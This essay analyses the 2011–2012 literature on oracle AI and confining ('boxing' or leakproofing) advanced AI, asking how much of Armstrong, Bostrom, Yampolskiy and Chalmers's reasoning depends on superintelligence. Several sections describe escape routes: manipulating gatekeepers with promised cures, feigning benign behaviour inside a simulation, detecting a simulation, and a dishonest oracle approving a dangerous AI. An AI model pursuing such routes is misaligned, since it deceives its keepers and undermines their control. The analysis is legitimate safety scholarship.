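# Did the oracle and leakproofing analyses of 2011–2012 assume superintelligence?

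## The texts and the levels of machine intelligence they discuss

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence that affects the world only by answering questions. The idea comes from a longer debate about how people might use a machine at least as intelligent as they are without losing control of it. A system that can only answer questions seems much safer than one that can run factories or move money. In 2011 and 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wrote the first detailed analyses of how to keep such a system confined. They took up a problem that the philosopher David Chalmers had posed in 2010.

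The word "superintelligence", meaning ability well above the human level, appears constantly in the oracle and leakproofing papers. It is less clear how much of their reasoning depends on assuming it. This matters because an argument that works only for a vastly superior mind is of little use to anyone who wants to confine a weaker one.

### Why confine an AI to answering questions

Armstrong (2012), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, defines an oracle as a confined AI with no physical manipulators, which people can reach only through text messages. He contrasts it with two bolder designs, the "genie", which tries to carry out its owner's wishes, and the "sovereign", which acts on its own goals. Yampolskiy (2012), in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, credits the oracle proposal to Bostrom and describes oracles ranging from a system that can answer any question to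 an expert on one topic that can reply only "yes", "no" or "unknown". The definition of an oracle does not specify how intelligent it is. This was still true in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), which defined an oracle purely by the lack of any action besides answering.

Confinement, or boxing, means keeping an AI in an environment where it cannot act on the outside world or send out information without its keepers' authorisation. Blocking action is mostly an engineering problem. Armstrong imagines the machine in a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), buried in a concrete bunker and surrounded by explosives that a human can set off. Controlling information is harder, because an oracle must give answers to be useful, and every answer reaches a person.

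The weak point of a boxed AI is the gatekeeper, the person who talks to it and could release it. In security, social engineering means getting people to do what one wants by persuasion, deception or pressure. For example, a thief who gets a password by phoning an employee and asking for it doesn't need to break the encryption. Armstrong calls social engineering the oracle's most dangerous tool. He pictures the oracle offering a world without disease or poverty, finding each individual's weaknesses, and exploiting rivalries inside the institution that runs it.

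Armstrong argues that a box is worth using even if an oracle might persuade someone to release it, because imperfect precautions still help. A physical box closes every escape route that needs machinery, and developers can add further safeguards, such as limits on the AI's output and attempts to shape its goals.

Armstrong also argues that people could agree more easily on what makes an oracle safe than on what makes an autonomous AI safe. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each build an autonomous AI around their own values and disagree about whether the result was safe, but they could all accept that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. He makes the comparison roughly mathematical using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. Human values take much more describing than the oracle's duties,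 so he estimates that a safe general AI is many orders of magnitude harder to build than a safe oracle, though he warns readers not to take the estimate too literally. It probably understates the difficulty of building a safe oracle, because he points out later in the paper that a rule about staying in the box requires a rigorous definition of what counts as the AI, including its copies, its slightly modified copies and any other program that behaves the same way.

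Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, proposed that developers create early AI systems inside simulated worlds and observe their behavior there before deciding whether to give them access to our world. He called the ideal version, in which nothing gets out, the "leakproof singularity". He judged it unattainable, though he thought the prospects were better for the earlier and less intelligent systems.

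### When the texts appeared

Chalmers presented the leakproof idea at the Singularity Summit in New York on 3 October 2009. Wood (2009) called his talk the best of that day's sessions in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, a blog post written the next day. His article followed in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010 and drew 26 published responses in the same journal. In one of them, *Leakproofing the Singularity*, Yampolskiy (2012) borrowed ideas from computer security to design a confinement protocol for a superintelligence. The publisher's record dates this paper to 1 January 2012, although the copyright line in the University of Louisville's repository reads 2011. Chalmers answered his commentators later in 2012 with *The Singularity: A Reply*.

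*Thinking Inside the Box*, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, is the longest treatment of oracles and deals with an oracle whose intelligence is at or above human level. *Minds and Machines* published it online in June 2012 and in print that November. Armstrong's shorter companion paper on risks and mitigation refers readers to it for the full analysis.

The companion paper dates from 2012, though some bibliographies give 2013. Armstrong's paper comes from a conference held in Thessaloniki in October 2011 and begins on page 335 of the proceedings, *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2012), edited by Vincent C. Müller. Yampolskiy's "Singularity Paradox" begins on page 397 of the same volume. Springer's page for the book dates the electronic edition to 23 August 2012 and the hardcover to 24 August, but lists the copyright as 2013, and the Future of Humanity Institute's own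 publication list also gives 2013. Armstrong cites *Thinking Inside the Box* as a work of 2011, so a version of that longer paper evidently existed well before the journal released it. The ideas therefore date from 2011, even where they were printed in 2012.

### Chalmers's scale and the intelligence explosion

"Superintelligent" can mean slightly better than the best human or unimaginably better, and authors do not always indicate which they have in mind. Chalmers supplies a scale with three marks on it:

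- AI is artificial intelligence of human level or greater, at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers reserves "superintelligence" for AI++. His definitions nest, so every AI++ is also an AI+ and an AI, but in his reply he describes plain AI as "human-level", and most of the discussion uses the label that way. His scale has no category for systems below the human level, which might well include a narrow expert oracle.

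Chalmers stipulates that a system that merely runs faster, with no other relevant change, is no more intelligent, so a mind of ordinary human quality running a thousand times faster than ours is AI and not AI+. Others would call it superhuman. Yampolskiy quotes the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who calls such a fast thinker "weak superhumanity". Chalmers grants in the reply that speed could have much the same practical effect as greater intelligence. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years, and compares the gap between it and us to the gap between humans and dogs, if not quite that between humans and mice. So when a text describes an oracle that outclasses people, its classification under Chalmers's definition depends on whether it thinks better or only faster.

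A single scale of intelligence also obscures differences between abilities. Chalmers assumes a general measure of intelligence for convenience, then shows that his main argument works without one, using particular capacities such as programming ability instead. Persuasion may be the most important capacity for a boxed AI, and skill at persuasion need not rise with skill at physics. Armstrong similarly observes that evolution has given humans strong social abilities and weaker scientific ones, so a machine that matched us socially would probably already be ahead of us in technical work. He doubts that "human level intelligence" is a meaningful term for a mind that may be alien to ours.

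These papers discuss human-level AI and superintelligence together because the first could lead to the second through an intelligence explosion. The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could build a successor better than itself, which could then do the same. Chalmers makes the argument more precise. Let δ be the margin by which the first AI+ exceeds its creator, and suppose that each machine can build another that is better by at least δ. After *n* generations, the lead over the original creator is at least *n*δ, which passes any fixed threshold, including AI++, once *n* is large enough.

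The argument then depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain led to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence would level off about 21% above where it started. The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised a similar objection. Chalmers replied that his definitions already require every gain to be at least δ. That is correct, but it leaves open whether real machines could keep making gains that large. He admits that he has no conclusive argument that AI++ is possible.

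The expected timing strongly influenced the literature. In Chalmers's cautious version, human-level AI arrives within centuries, AI+ within decades of that, and AI++ within decades again, though he thought "within years" a reasonable guess for the later two steps. Yampolskiy writes that researchers generally assume an intelligence explosion will come shortly after the first machine with human-level performance on all tasks. On that view, oracles would stay at human level only briefly, so it is natural to plan for what comes next. Armstrong takes no position on how likely either level is. He mentions Good's intelligence explosion but stops short of predicting one, since the speed of researchers might not be what limits hardware progress. He argues instead that a human-comparable AI could become formidable by running fast, consulting huge stores of data, and being copied at its best moments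 to form a committee of specialists that no human group could out-think.

### Scope, illustration and premise

A text can involve superintelligence as its stated scope, as an illustration, or as a required premise, and these are easy to confuse. Suppose a museum hires a consultant to write a report on security, and the consultant states that its subject is the most gifted burglar in the world. That is the report's stated scope. In the chapter on staff, the burglar charms a night guard into opening a side door. Here the burglar's genius is an illustration, because an ordinary con artist might manage the same thing. The chapter on locks argues that no lock on the market is good enough, because this burglar can open any lock made by someone less skilled. Here the genius is a required premise, because the argument fails if the burglar is average.

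Replacing the superintelligence with a weaker system also tests whether the conclusions of the papers about confinement depend on superintelligence. Armstrong describes his subject as the boxing of "a potentially unfriendly superintelligence", and he tells readers always to assume that a useful oracle is considerably more intelligent than its programmers. Yet his argument that rival groups could agree on what a safe oracle is does not depend on the oracle's intelligence, so it would hold even for an unintelligent one.

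His proposal for testing oracles is another case. Ask only questions that humans could answer themselves given enough time, wait for the replies, then pick a thousand at random and check them exhaustively. If all thousand are right, ordinary statistics gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of the answers are wrong. The calculation is the same for a stupid oracle and a brilliant one, provided that neither can predict which answers the humans will check. (It is also equally limited for both, since one well-placed lie among ten thousand honest answers would probably slip through.)

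Armstrong's doubts about restricting what an oracle learns depend on the oracle being better than humans at inference. Any question people ask it carries information about them and their world. He argues that a superintelligence would be better than we are at approximating the ideal method of drawing conclusions from data, so we could not know how much we were revealing. If the oracle reasoned no better than its keepers, they could make a fair estimate by asking what they themselves would infer from the same questions. The oracle's advantage would not need to be anywhere near as large as a human's over a mouse.

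Occasionally an author states which level of intelligence he is discussing. Armstrong considers leaving a "honey-pot", a forbidden prize, within the oracle's reach to see whether it breaks the rules. He thinks this is important during early development but nearly useless against a superintelligence, which would recognise the trap. This is direct evidence that he considered weaker systems. The substitution test alone cannot show this, because an argument may apply to cases its author never considered. It also cannot show that a weaker oracle would succeed in manipulating anyone, because that depends on how people behave when a machine is trying to persuade them.

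## Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom: an oracle at human level or above

In the second section of *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) assume, unless they note otherwise, that the oracle is "of human-equivalent intelligence or beyond". They add that less capable systems are "unlikely to pose much of a threat".

The first statement sets human level as the minimum, so the paper covers both an oracle about as clever as an ordinary person and one that surpasses us as we surpass mice. In Chalmers's terms, it covers AI, AI+ and AI++. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom don't specify which human the oracle must equal, and a gatekeeper might find a gifted negotiator much harder to resist than an average adult. But under any reading of "human-equivalent", the paper applies to oracles that are not vastly superior to us.

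The second statement is a claim about the world, and Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom give no argument for it there. They also hedge it with "unlikely" and "much of", which leave room for some danger. The claim is easier to believe if "threat" means existential risk than if it includes security breaches. Armstrong's concern in the companion paper is existential risk, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. A feeble oracle that tricked one technician into revealing a password would hardly count as a threat by that standard.

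Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom may have reasoned that a system less intelligent than its keepers would be worse than they are at planning and persuasion, and that they could catch its mistakes. But that treats intelligence as a single quantity, and a machine below human level overall might still be excellent at flattery. The rest of the paper doesn't depend on the claim and, because it is about oracles at human level or above, doesn't establish it either. The scope sentence is evidence that three well-informed people believed the claim in 2012, but very little evidence that they were right.

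### Passages that aim higher

Elsewhere the authors have superintelligence in mind. The abstract of *Thinking inside the box* begins with the point that human intelligence is probably not the upper limit for machines. It then describes the safety problem as one about superintelligent systems, which would have great power to direct the future according to goals that might be flawed. Armstrong gives some of the reasoning in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. The human brain evolved under constraints that computers don't face, such as the food supply and the width of the birth canal.

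The stated aim of boxing a "potentially unfriendly superintelligence" whose goals may conflict with human welfare is equally ambitious. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also set the rule that people should presume a useful oracle is considerably more intelligent than its programmers.

These passages are compatible with the scope sentence, which covers every oracle at human level or above, while the abstract and the stated aim are about superintelligent ones. Similarly, a building code might apply to every structure of two storeys or more, although the engineers who drafted it were mostly worried about skyscrapers.

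The rule about programmers falls somewhere in between. It is advice for people who design checks, and in the companion paper Armstrong then warns that naive tricks are unlikely to work. The rule compares the oracle only with the people who built it. A machine could be much more intelligent than its programmers and still be less intelligent than the cleverest person alive, and Chalmers would not call such a machine AI+.

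The rule's justification depends on the word "useful", since people would consult an oracle mainly about things they can't work out for themselves. That is often true, but a machine can also be useful because it is fast or never gets bored. An assistant of average ability that had read every paper on a rare disease would be worth consulting. Armstrong's proposal for testing oracles relies on questions that humans could answer given enough time, so he evidently thought an oracle could be useful by saving labour. The rule is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't establish that every useful oracle would be smarter than humans.

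### Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom take intelligence to imply the ability to achieve goals, so they expect a superintelligent system to be "significantly better" than humans at achieving its own. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong concludes that superintelligence would produce a "risky power differential" between machines and people.

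"Significantly better" is the only threshold they give, which is low compared with Chalmers's mouse. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set a much higher one, defining a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. He ruled out Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it was good at only one thing and was not vastly better than the best humans even at that. He also ruled out the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but is too loosely joined to count as an intellect, since, for example, nobody can have a conversation with it. Armstrong lists this paper in his bibliography, so the stricter definition was available. The 2012 wording also covers a machine that is a good deal more effective than people but does not vastly outperform them.

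A definition based on goals also differs from Chalmers's in counting speed. A negotiator who can think for a week about every reply will get her way more often than one who has to answer at once. A mind that is fast but otherwise ordinary, which Chalmers classes as plain AI, could therefore qualify as superintelligent for Armstrong and his co-authors.

The scope sentence includes human-equivalent oracles and excludes weaker ones as little threat, which suggests that the authors think the danger starts around human level. This seems to conflict with the view that the danger comes from a difference in power, since a machine exactly equal to us at achieving goals would not be dangerous for that reason. The two views are consistent if a machine with human-level abilities would in practice get more done than a human. The authors believe it would, because software can run fast and people can copy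 it.

The definition fits the weakest oracles badly. A pocket calculator answers questions, but it isn't trying to achieve anything. Whether a more capable oracle would need goals was disputed. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the oracle chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that an AI giving superintelligent answers would need goals to decide what information to gather and which lines of thought to follow. According to the guide, Bostrom allows that an oracle might be either a tool with no aims of its own or a rational agent that can act only by answering. If Yudkowsky is right, goals become unavoidable as answers get better. That would be a better reason than the scope sentence gives for thinking weak oracles safer.

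### What they say about weaker systems

The phrase "unless noted otherwise" allows exceptions, and Armstrong and colleagues make several. They write that an oracle confined to one domain is "less of a risk", and give the example of an oracle skilled at the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. Such an oracle could be very valuable to an aircraft manufacturer for calculating the drag on a wing, without knowing anything about people, including its gatekeepers.

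Such an oracle could still be far better than any human in its own field. *Superintelligence 15* records Bostrom's remark that narrow superintelligent oracles already exist, in the form of calculators. The fluid-flow oracle is safer mainly because it cannot understand or influence people. Bostrom had made a similar distinction in 2003, when he thought that specialised superintelligences, able to think only about a restricted set of problems, might be feasible, whereas a general superintelligence could take the initiative and make its own plans.

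Armstrong hints at another advantage of technical oracles. One precaution in the companion paper is to run the oracle inside several layers of simulated reality, and he considers this useful when both the oracle and the questions are highly technical. He doesn't explain why, but presumably a question about turbulence reveals little about the person who asks it, so the oracle has less evidence for detecting the simulation.

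A narrow oracle may be "less of a risk", but it can still do harm. Armstrong notes that owners could put an oracle to selfish or destructive uses, and that true answers can themselves be dangerous. A narrow oracle is no safer in this respect, because one that specializes in explosives could give its owners dangerous knowledge even if it obeyed them perfectly. The paper's comparison concerns what the oracle might do to its keepers, where its lack of social skill matters a great deal.

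Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that projects with a limited oracle will race to build stronger ones. The danger comes from competition between developers, so the argument holds even if the first oracle is not very intelligent. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong similarly doubts that anyone could persuade the world to give up AI research, or to accept the draconian checks that would reliably stop narrow research from leading to general AI.

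The race can produce a dangerous oracle only if developers can turn a narrow system into a general one, which may not be possible for some narrow systems. Improving methods for the Navier–Stokes equations, for example, might never lead to a machine that understands people. Developers must also think that a stronger oracle is worth the added risk, which seems likely enough when a rival is close behind. The prediction is plausible for the field as a whole, even if many projects would stop at a profitable narrow product.

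Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also suggest that an oracle may be able to certify less intelligent AIs as safe. These AIs need not be below human level, since a system can be less intelligent than the oracle and still more intelligent than we are. The oracle might find flaws that human inspectors would miss, but people would have to trust its verdict, and a dishonest oracle could approve a dangerous AI that would later help it escape. So the plan works only if people have already established that the oracle, the most intelligent system involved, can be trusted.

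The authors also consider an oracle whose intelligence rises gradually, and they require any method that controls it at the start to keep working as it becomes more intelligent. The weak stage therefore matters even if weak oracles are harmless, because developers put the controls in place then. In the companion paper, Armstrong discusses one case, a system that developers train through human feedback. It may seem to have learned what they mean by their rules, but they can't be sure that its concepts will keep the same meaning once training ends and it takes on a new role. He adds that this training teaches the system how useful social engineering is, because it learns which responses make people reward it. A system could pick up that habit long before it was skilled enough to do damage with it.

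How serious this is depends on how gradual the rise is. Bostrom thought in 2003 that the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. Developers could retest their controls at each new level if the rise took several years, but if it took a few days they would have to rely on whatever they had installed while the system was still weak.

The table below sorts the passages by the level of ability they concern.

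| Level | Position taken by Armstrong and colleagues | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|
| Below human level | Less capable systems are "unlikely to pose much of a threat" | An assertion without an argument |
| Below human level outside one field | Domain-limited oracles are "less of a risk" | Some risk remains, and skill within the field may be superhuman |
| Below human level, for now | Projects with limited oracles will race towards stronger ones | The danger comes from later systems |
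| Human level | The oracle is "of human-equivalent intelligence or beyond" | A floor for the whole paper |
| Above human level | A superintelligent system would have great power to direct the future | No threshold beyond "significantly better" than humans |
| Above the programmers' level | People should presume that a useful oracle is considerably more intelligent than its programmers | A rule of caution |
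| Below the oracle's own level | An oracle may certify less intelligent AIs as safe | The certified AIs could be above or below human level |
| Rising through the levels | Control must carry over as intelligence grows | Weak systems matter because of what they become |

### Why a broadly useful oracle might have to be a strong one

There seems to be plenty of room between an expert on fluid flow and an oracle of human-level intelligence. One can imagine a machine that gives decent advice on business, law and medicine while falling well short of a competent adult in general. The authors have an argument that this middle ground is mostly empty:

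1. Useful answers about human affairs require an understanding of human concepts.
2. Understanding human concepts is probably an AI-complete problem.
3. A system that can solve an AI-complete problem can solve the other main problems of AI too.
4. So an oracle that is good at questions about human affairs is probably good at everything.

Suppose a city asks an oracle how to shorten hospital waiting times. Locking the doors or raising the price of treatment until nobody came would achieve this. To avoid such answers, the oracle needs knowledge of what hospitals are for, how patients behave, and what voters would regard as cheating, because no official will have written all of this into the question. Follow-up questions would involve family life, money, religion and the fear of death, so the oracle would soon need most of what an adult knows about the world.

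Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* traces the term "AI-complete" to Fanya Montalvo in the 1980s. It imitates "NP-complete", a term from the theory of computation. A fast method for solving any NP-complete problem would give fast methods for a whole large class of problems. For years people used "AI-complete" loosely. A 1991 entry in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, applied it to problems whose solution presupposes human-level intelligence, such as seeing or using language as well as a human does. Yampolskiy also lists foreign policy, which is clearly a matter of human affairs, as a candidate. He takes that suggestion from a 1988 paper by J. C. Mallery that also appears in Armstrong's bibliography.

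Yampolskiy tried to make the idea exact by imagining a "human oracle", a function that returns whatever human minds could return for a given input. (This is the computer science sense of "oracle", unrelated to boxed machines.) An AI problem is any problem that the human oracle can solve, and *H* is the set of all such problems. A problem *C* is AI-complete if it belongs to *H* and a program can convert every other problem in *H* into *C* in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

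His first example is the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in a written conversation. He argues that the test is AI-complete because any problem a human could solve can be asked as a question during it, and a machine that passes should give the answer a human would. Human-level question answering is also AI-complete, because a machine with access to such an answerer could pass the Turing test by turning each remark into a question for it.

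The proof supports the third step of the argument only for an answerer that accepts any question, because it relies on people being able to pose every other problem as a question. By the same reasoning, chess is not AI-complete, since a starting position can encode very little. An oracle for hospital policy falls between these cases, and the proof doesn't show how much general ability it would need.

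Yampolskiy adds that question answering is AI-complete only if a question can draw on earlier ones. He thought that machines could already handle isolated queries, and cited Watson, the IBM program that had performed remarkably well against human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. One precaution that Armstrong and his co-authors discuss is to reset the oracle after each run, which would leave it with only isolated queries. A much weaker machine would not necessarily be good enough even then, because the oracle's keepers could include the full transcript of the conversation so far in a single query, as Yampolskiy allows in another of his proofs.

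Even if every step holds, the argument establishes only human-level ability. AI problems are, by definition, problems that humans can solve. Yampolskiy describes one human oracle that combines the abilities of all human minds and another that gives the average human answer. A machine that matched the first would equal the best specialist in every field, and so would outdo its programmers at most things, while one that matched the second would have the abilities of an ordinary adult. Neither would have to surpass the best humans at anything, so neither would be a superintelligence as Bostrom used the term in 2003. AI-completeness gives the authors a reason to set their minimum at human level, but they need other reasons to worry about anything higher.

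### Where the argument could fail

The first step is the most doubtful, because an oracle might be useful long before it reached human level. The working notes *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?* discuss machine translation, which people sometimes describe as AI-complete, meaning that solving it takes human-level performance. Translation programs were already doing a serviceable job on many texts when general AI still seemed a long way off. Translating a novel superbly is much harder than translating a menu for a tourist, because the translator may have to work out how the author expected readers to think about one character's changing relationship with another, and how that would affect a third.

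If advice about human affairs is like translation, there could be many oracles that are well below human level but still useful to many people. Armstrong and his co-authors could reply that nobody would bury a machine in a concrete bunker to get mediocre advice. They are interested in answers good enough to justify boxing, and the requirement of real understanding is more convincing for those answers. But this reply would support a different conclusion, that the oracles most worth boxing are strong. It would leave open how many weaker ones people would build and consult without a box.

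The same notes also cast doubt on the third step. A program that translated difficult mathematics books perfectly might in some sense understand the mathematics, but it could use that understanding only for translation. Nobody could ask it a question, and it might be unable to prove a theorem or propose a new definition. The notes conclude that no narrowly scoped problem can be AI-complete.

This objection is good for translation but weaker for an oracle, because people can get at whatever an oracle understands by asking it questions. The objection is stronger for abilities that a single answer doesn't exercise. An oracle might explain very well how confidence tricksters operate and still be unable to sustain a deception over fifty conversations. It would also need a reason to try, and the argument from AI-completeness doesn't address an oracle's goals.

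Also, not all valuable questions concern human affairs, as the paper's example shows. Engineering does involve human purposes, because the most efficient wing the equations allow may be one no airline could afford to maintain. But an engineer can supply that knowledge after reading the answer. A society could benefit greatly from a collection of narrow technical oracles if it relied on humans to understand people.

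According to *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom gave a different version of the point in 2014, arguing that the ability to make a good oracle probably brings with it the ability to make a generally capable AI. This claim is about what developers can do, so it would hold even if their oracle could only answer questions. It also strengthens the prediction of a race, since a team with a good oracle would already have most of the knowledge needed to build something more dangerous.

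How much the scope sentence leaves out depends on whether the argument works. If it does, almost the only oracles below human level are narrow ones, and the dismissal of less capable systems is little more than the reasonable claim that narrow systems, such as an expert on fluid flow, are not very threatening. If it fails, the dismissal also covers a large class of oracles that know something about everything and are useful to ordinary people, and the authors give no argument that those are not very threatening.

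### The verdict on oracles

In the version of its abstract held by Oxford's repository, *Thinking inside the box* (2012) concludes that "this form of limited AI might be safer than unrestricted AI" but is still potentially dangerous. An oracle is limited in what it can do, not in how intelligent it is. The comparison is between an AI that can only answer questions and one that can act freely, so it doesn't show how a weak oracle compares with a strong one.

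Armstrong is more definite in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, where he calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs. The argument for this is that an unrestricted AI can do everything an oracle can and more, so confining a given machine only removes ways for it to cause harm. But people may trust a machine more because it is confined, or build one that they would otherwise have considered too dangerous, so the "might" in the longer paper is easier to defend. Bostrom was cautious again in 2014. *Superintelligence 15* reports his view that the ranking of oracles, genies and sovereigns by safety is less obvious than it looks, partly because some designs depend heavily on a single human.

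Armstrong is confident that oracles are safer than the alternative, but not that they are safe. He finds the review of control methods "a generally discouraging exercise", and he insists in the companion paper that boxing alone could never make a superintelligent AI safe. He still recommends that research on highly intelligent AI move towards the oracle model. In the paper's last line, he hopes only that the creation of superhuman AI "may turn out to be potentially survivable".

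## Chalmers: confinement fails by degrees as intelligence rises

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom mostly discuss human-level and smarter oracles together. Chalmers drew finer distinctions two years earlier in *The Singularity*. He thinks it is almost certainly impossible to confine an AI++, a machine as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. He is moderately hopeful about confining human-level AI and the early stages of AI+, which is more intelligent than any human. He thinks how well people could confine an AI+ depends largely on whether anyone talks to it.

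Chalmers argues that developers who tried to build a benign machine would want to check that they had succeeded before giving it free access to our world. Checking a machine with a body is dangerous, because it could hurt people and might compete with them for space and energy. He therefore suggests creating AI in a simulated world inside a computer, where it can do as it likes without acting directly on anything outside. The simulation's own laws would rule out escape. One of his maxims is "no red pills", after the pill that gets people out of the simulation in the film *The Matrix*. The machines might even design better machines over many cycles, up to AI++, while people watched to see whether it was safe to let them out.

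### Watching is already a leak

Chalmers concedes that a truly leakproof world is "impossible, or at least pointless". An AI that is useful or interesting must have some effect on us, and at a minimum we must be able to observe it, which means that information leaves the simulation.

This step doesn't require the system to be intelligent. A biologist who watches a simulated ant colony and then changes her mind about real ants has let information out of the simulation. The step proves little about danger, because it applies even to ants that aren't trying to influence her.

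The amount of information that gets out can also vary widely. In his 2012 reply to the philosopher Jesse Prinz, Chalmers imagines superintelligent beings who run millions of simulated universes at once, leave them unattended, and collect statistics at the end. He thinks these beings may well be able to make such simulations fairly safe, and that the greatest danger comes from simulations that someone observes. A table of averages gives an inhabitant much less chance to influence the reader than a live view of everything it does. But keepers could hardly learn from averages whether a particular AI was benign.

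The creators will presumably also keep a way to give the AI more access, such as a connection to the internet or to machinery. Many of the benefits of an AI+ may depend on such access. The AI can then get out by persuading the people in charge instead of defeating the simulation. This route too exists at any level of intelligence, but it is useless to a system that can't influence people.

### What it takes to be let out

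From this point the AI's ability matters. Chalmers first imagines an AI+ that knows we exist and can communicate with us. It could "presumably" do or say many things to win access. For example, it could promise to cure diseases, end poverty and save people who might otherwise die in the coming days. If it had some understanding of human psychology, it would have many other ways to win access.

An AI that offers cures doesn't need much skill at persuasion, but people must believe it could deliver them. An AI+ is credible when it offers something that human researchers have failed to achieve. A machine of average human ability would be less convincing, because its keepers could reasonably ask why it should succeed where whole laboratories had not. It might have a good answer, for instance that it could work as ten thousand copies. Chalmers doesn't discuss such an offer from a machine of average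 human ability, though he cites in a footnote Eliezer Yudkowsky's box experiments, in which a human plays the AI.

He is much more definite about an AI++. It could reverse-engineer human psychology, that is, work out how our minds produce our behavior, and so determine which messages would get it released. If an AI++ is communicating with us and wants to leave, he writes, "it will". His confidence comes from the size of the gap. A person who understands what attracts and frightens mice can usually get a mouse to go where she wants, and the mouse has no idea what she is doing. (People also fail to keep mice out of their kitchens, so even a gap this large doesn't guarantee success at everything.)

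Chalmers also assumes that some message to the keeper would get the AI released. If no such message exists, an AI++ can't find one, however well it understands her. Such a message is less likely to exist if the AI can send only a few words, or if the keeper can't release it on her own. Greater intelligence helps the AI search for a message, but it doesn't increase the number of messages its keepers allow.

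Refusing to talk to an AI++ would not be enough to confine it. If it had access to human texts, it could use them to model our psychology and then behave, inside its own world, in whatever way would lead an observer to let it out. Suppose the keepers plan to release any system that shares food with its weaker neighbors. An AI++ that had read enough about people could guess that they were looking for something like this, and share its food. The keepers built the virtual world to find out whether the AI was benign, but they would learn nothing about that from watching it.

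They must therefore stop information from leaking in as well as out. In the 2009 talk, as Wood reports it, Chalmers called this the key to a controllable singularity and said the simulated minds should not see how their observers react to them. In the article he adds that the virtual world is itself a source of information, because people designed it. He advises them to minimize design quirks and any hint of a designer. He jokes about an "unintelligent design" movement among the inhabitants, who would search their world for signs of their creators' weaknesses.

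Hiding a simulation from its inhabitants may be difficult even at lower levels of intelligence. Gwern, a commenter on Wood's post, pointed out that ordinary programs have often detected that they were running on a simulated computer. Human programmers worked out how to do this, so it didn't take superhuman intelligence. But they knew what simulated computers were and what to look for, whereas an AI that had never heard of our world would have to think of the possibility itself.

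Chalmers thinks an AI++ might do that, and that even without any hints it might devise strategies based on the mere possibility that designers of various sorts exist. He concludes that the leakproof singularity is an unattainable ideal and that a superintelligence that wants to escape almost certainly will. This conclusion depends on a very high level of intelligence. An AI+ that was only slightly more intelligent than the best human and knew nothing about people would have very little information to work with, and Chalmers doesn't argue that it would escape.

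### Better prospects for early systems

Chalmers still recommends virtual worlds, because the prospects for confinement are better with "the early stages of AI and AI+". If people avoid red pills and don't communicate with the systems, he thinks it "not unreasonable" to expect at least an initial period in which they can observe the systems without giving them control over our world. The method is not foolproof, but it is almost certainly safer than giving AI a physical body, so he says we should certainly use it.

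The systems Chalmers is hopeful about confining all at least match an average human, since even plain AI meets that standard. They also all fall within the range that Armstrong and his co-authors set for their own paper. Chalmers therefore believes that confinement could work for a while on a machine that is our equal or somewhat better. He doesn't estimate how long this would last or how far into AI+ it would extend.

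Chalmers gives reasons to think that keepers could prolong confinement. The host computer limits the speed and capacity of the minds inside a virtual world, and simulating an entire physical world would take enormous processing power. Designers could reduce the load by giving the world simple physics and running the minds as separate processes. The inhabitants would then presumably find no brains in their bodies, would probably conclude that mind and body are separate, and would have trouble improving minds they couldn't locate. An intelligence explosion inside such a world might be limited, at least while our own computing power is. Chalmers sees some advantage in this, because people could examine early systems without worrying about an explosion. Elsewhere in the article, he suggests also limiting an explosion by giving the first systems a strong aversion to creating successors.

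If the keepers dislike what they see, they can leave the systems in isolation. Chalmers says that switching the simulation off may be out of the question, because it would be a form of genocide if the systems are conscious. But the keepers could slow the simulation's clock. At a thousandth of normal speed, a system that needed a year of its own time to design a successor would take a thousand of our years. Slowing an AI++ would not make it less intelligent, so this helps mainly before a system reaches that level. If the systems prove helpful, the keepers can allow limited communication, and later connect them to bodies in our world and give them access to their own code.

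In a footnote, Chalmers suggests that the time to decide is perhaps when the systems start to design systems as intelligent as themselves. He presumably means systems of roughly human ability, since humans would reach the same point by building human-level AI. The keepers would then decide well before AI++, while they still had a reasonable chance of judging for themselves.

This optimism is hard to extend to an oracle, because the better prospects for confinement depend on avoiding communication and an oracle communicates by definition. Asking it questions also breaks Chalmers's maxim of minimizing input. So a human-level oracle that converses with its keepers is covered neither by the case he is hopeful about nor by his claim that an AI++ will escape.

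### A question-answerer without goals

Earlier in the article, Chalmers discusses constraints that developers might build into an AI. They could limit its capacities so that it answers questions or carries out specified tasks but has no goals of its own. He writes that such an AI might, on the face of it, pose fewer risks than an autonomous one, at least with a responsible controller.

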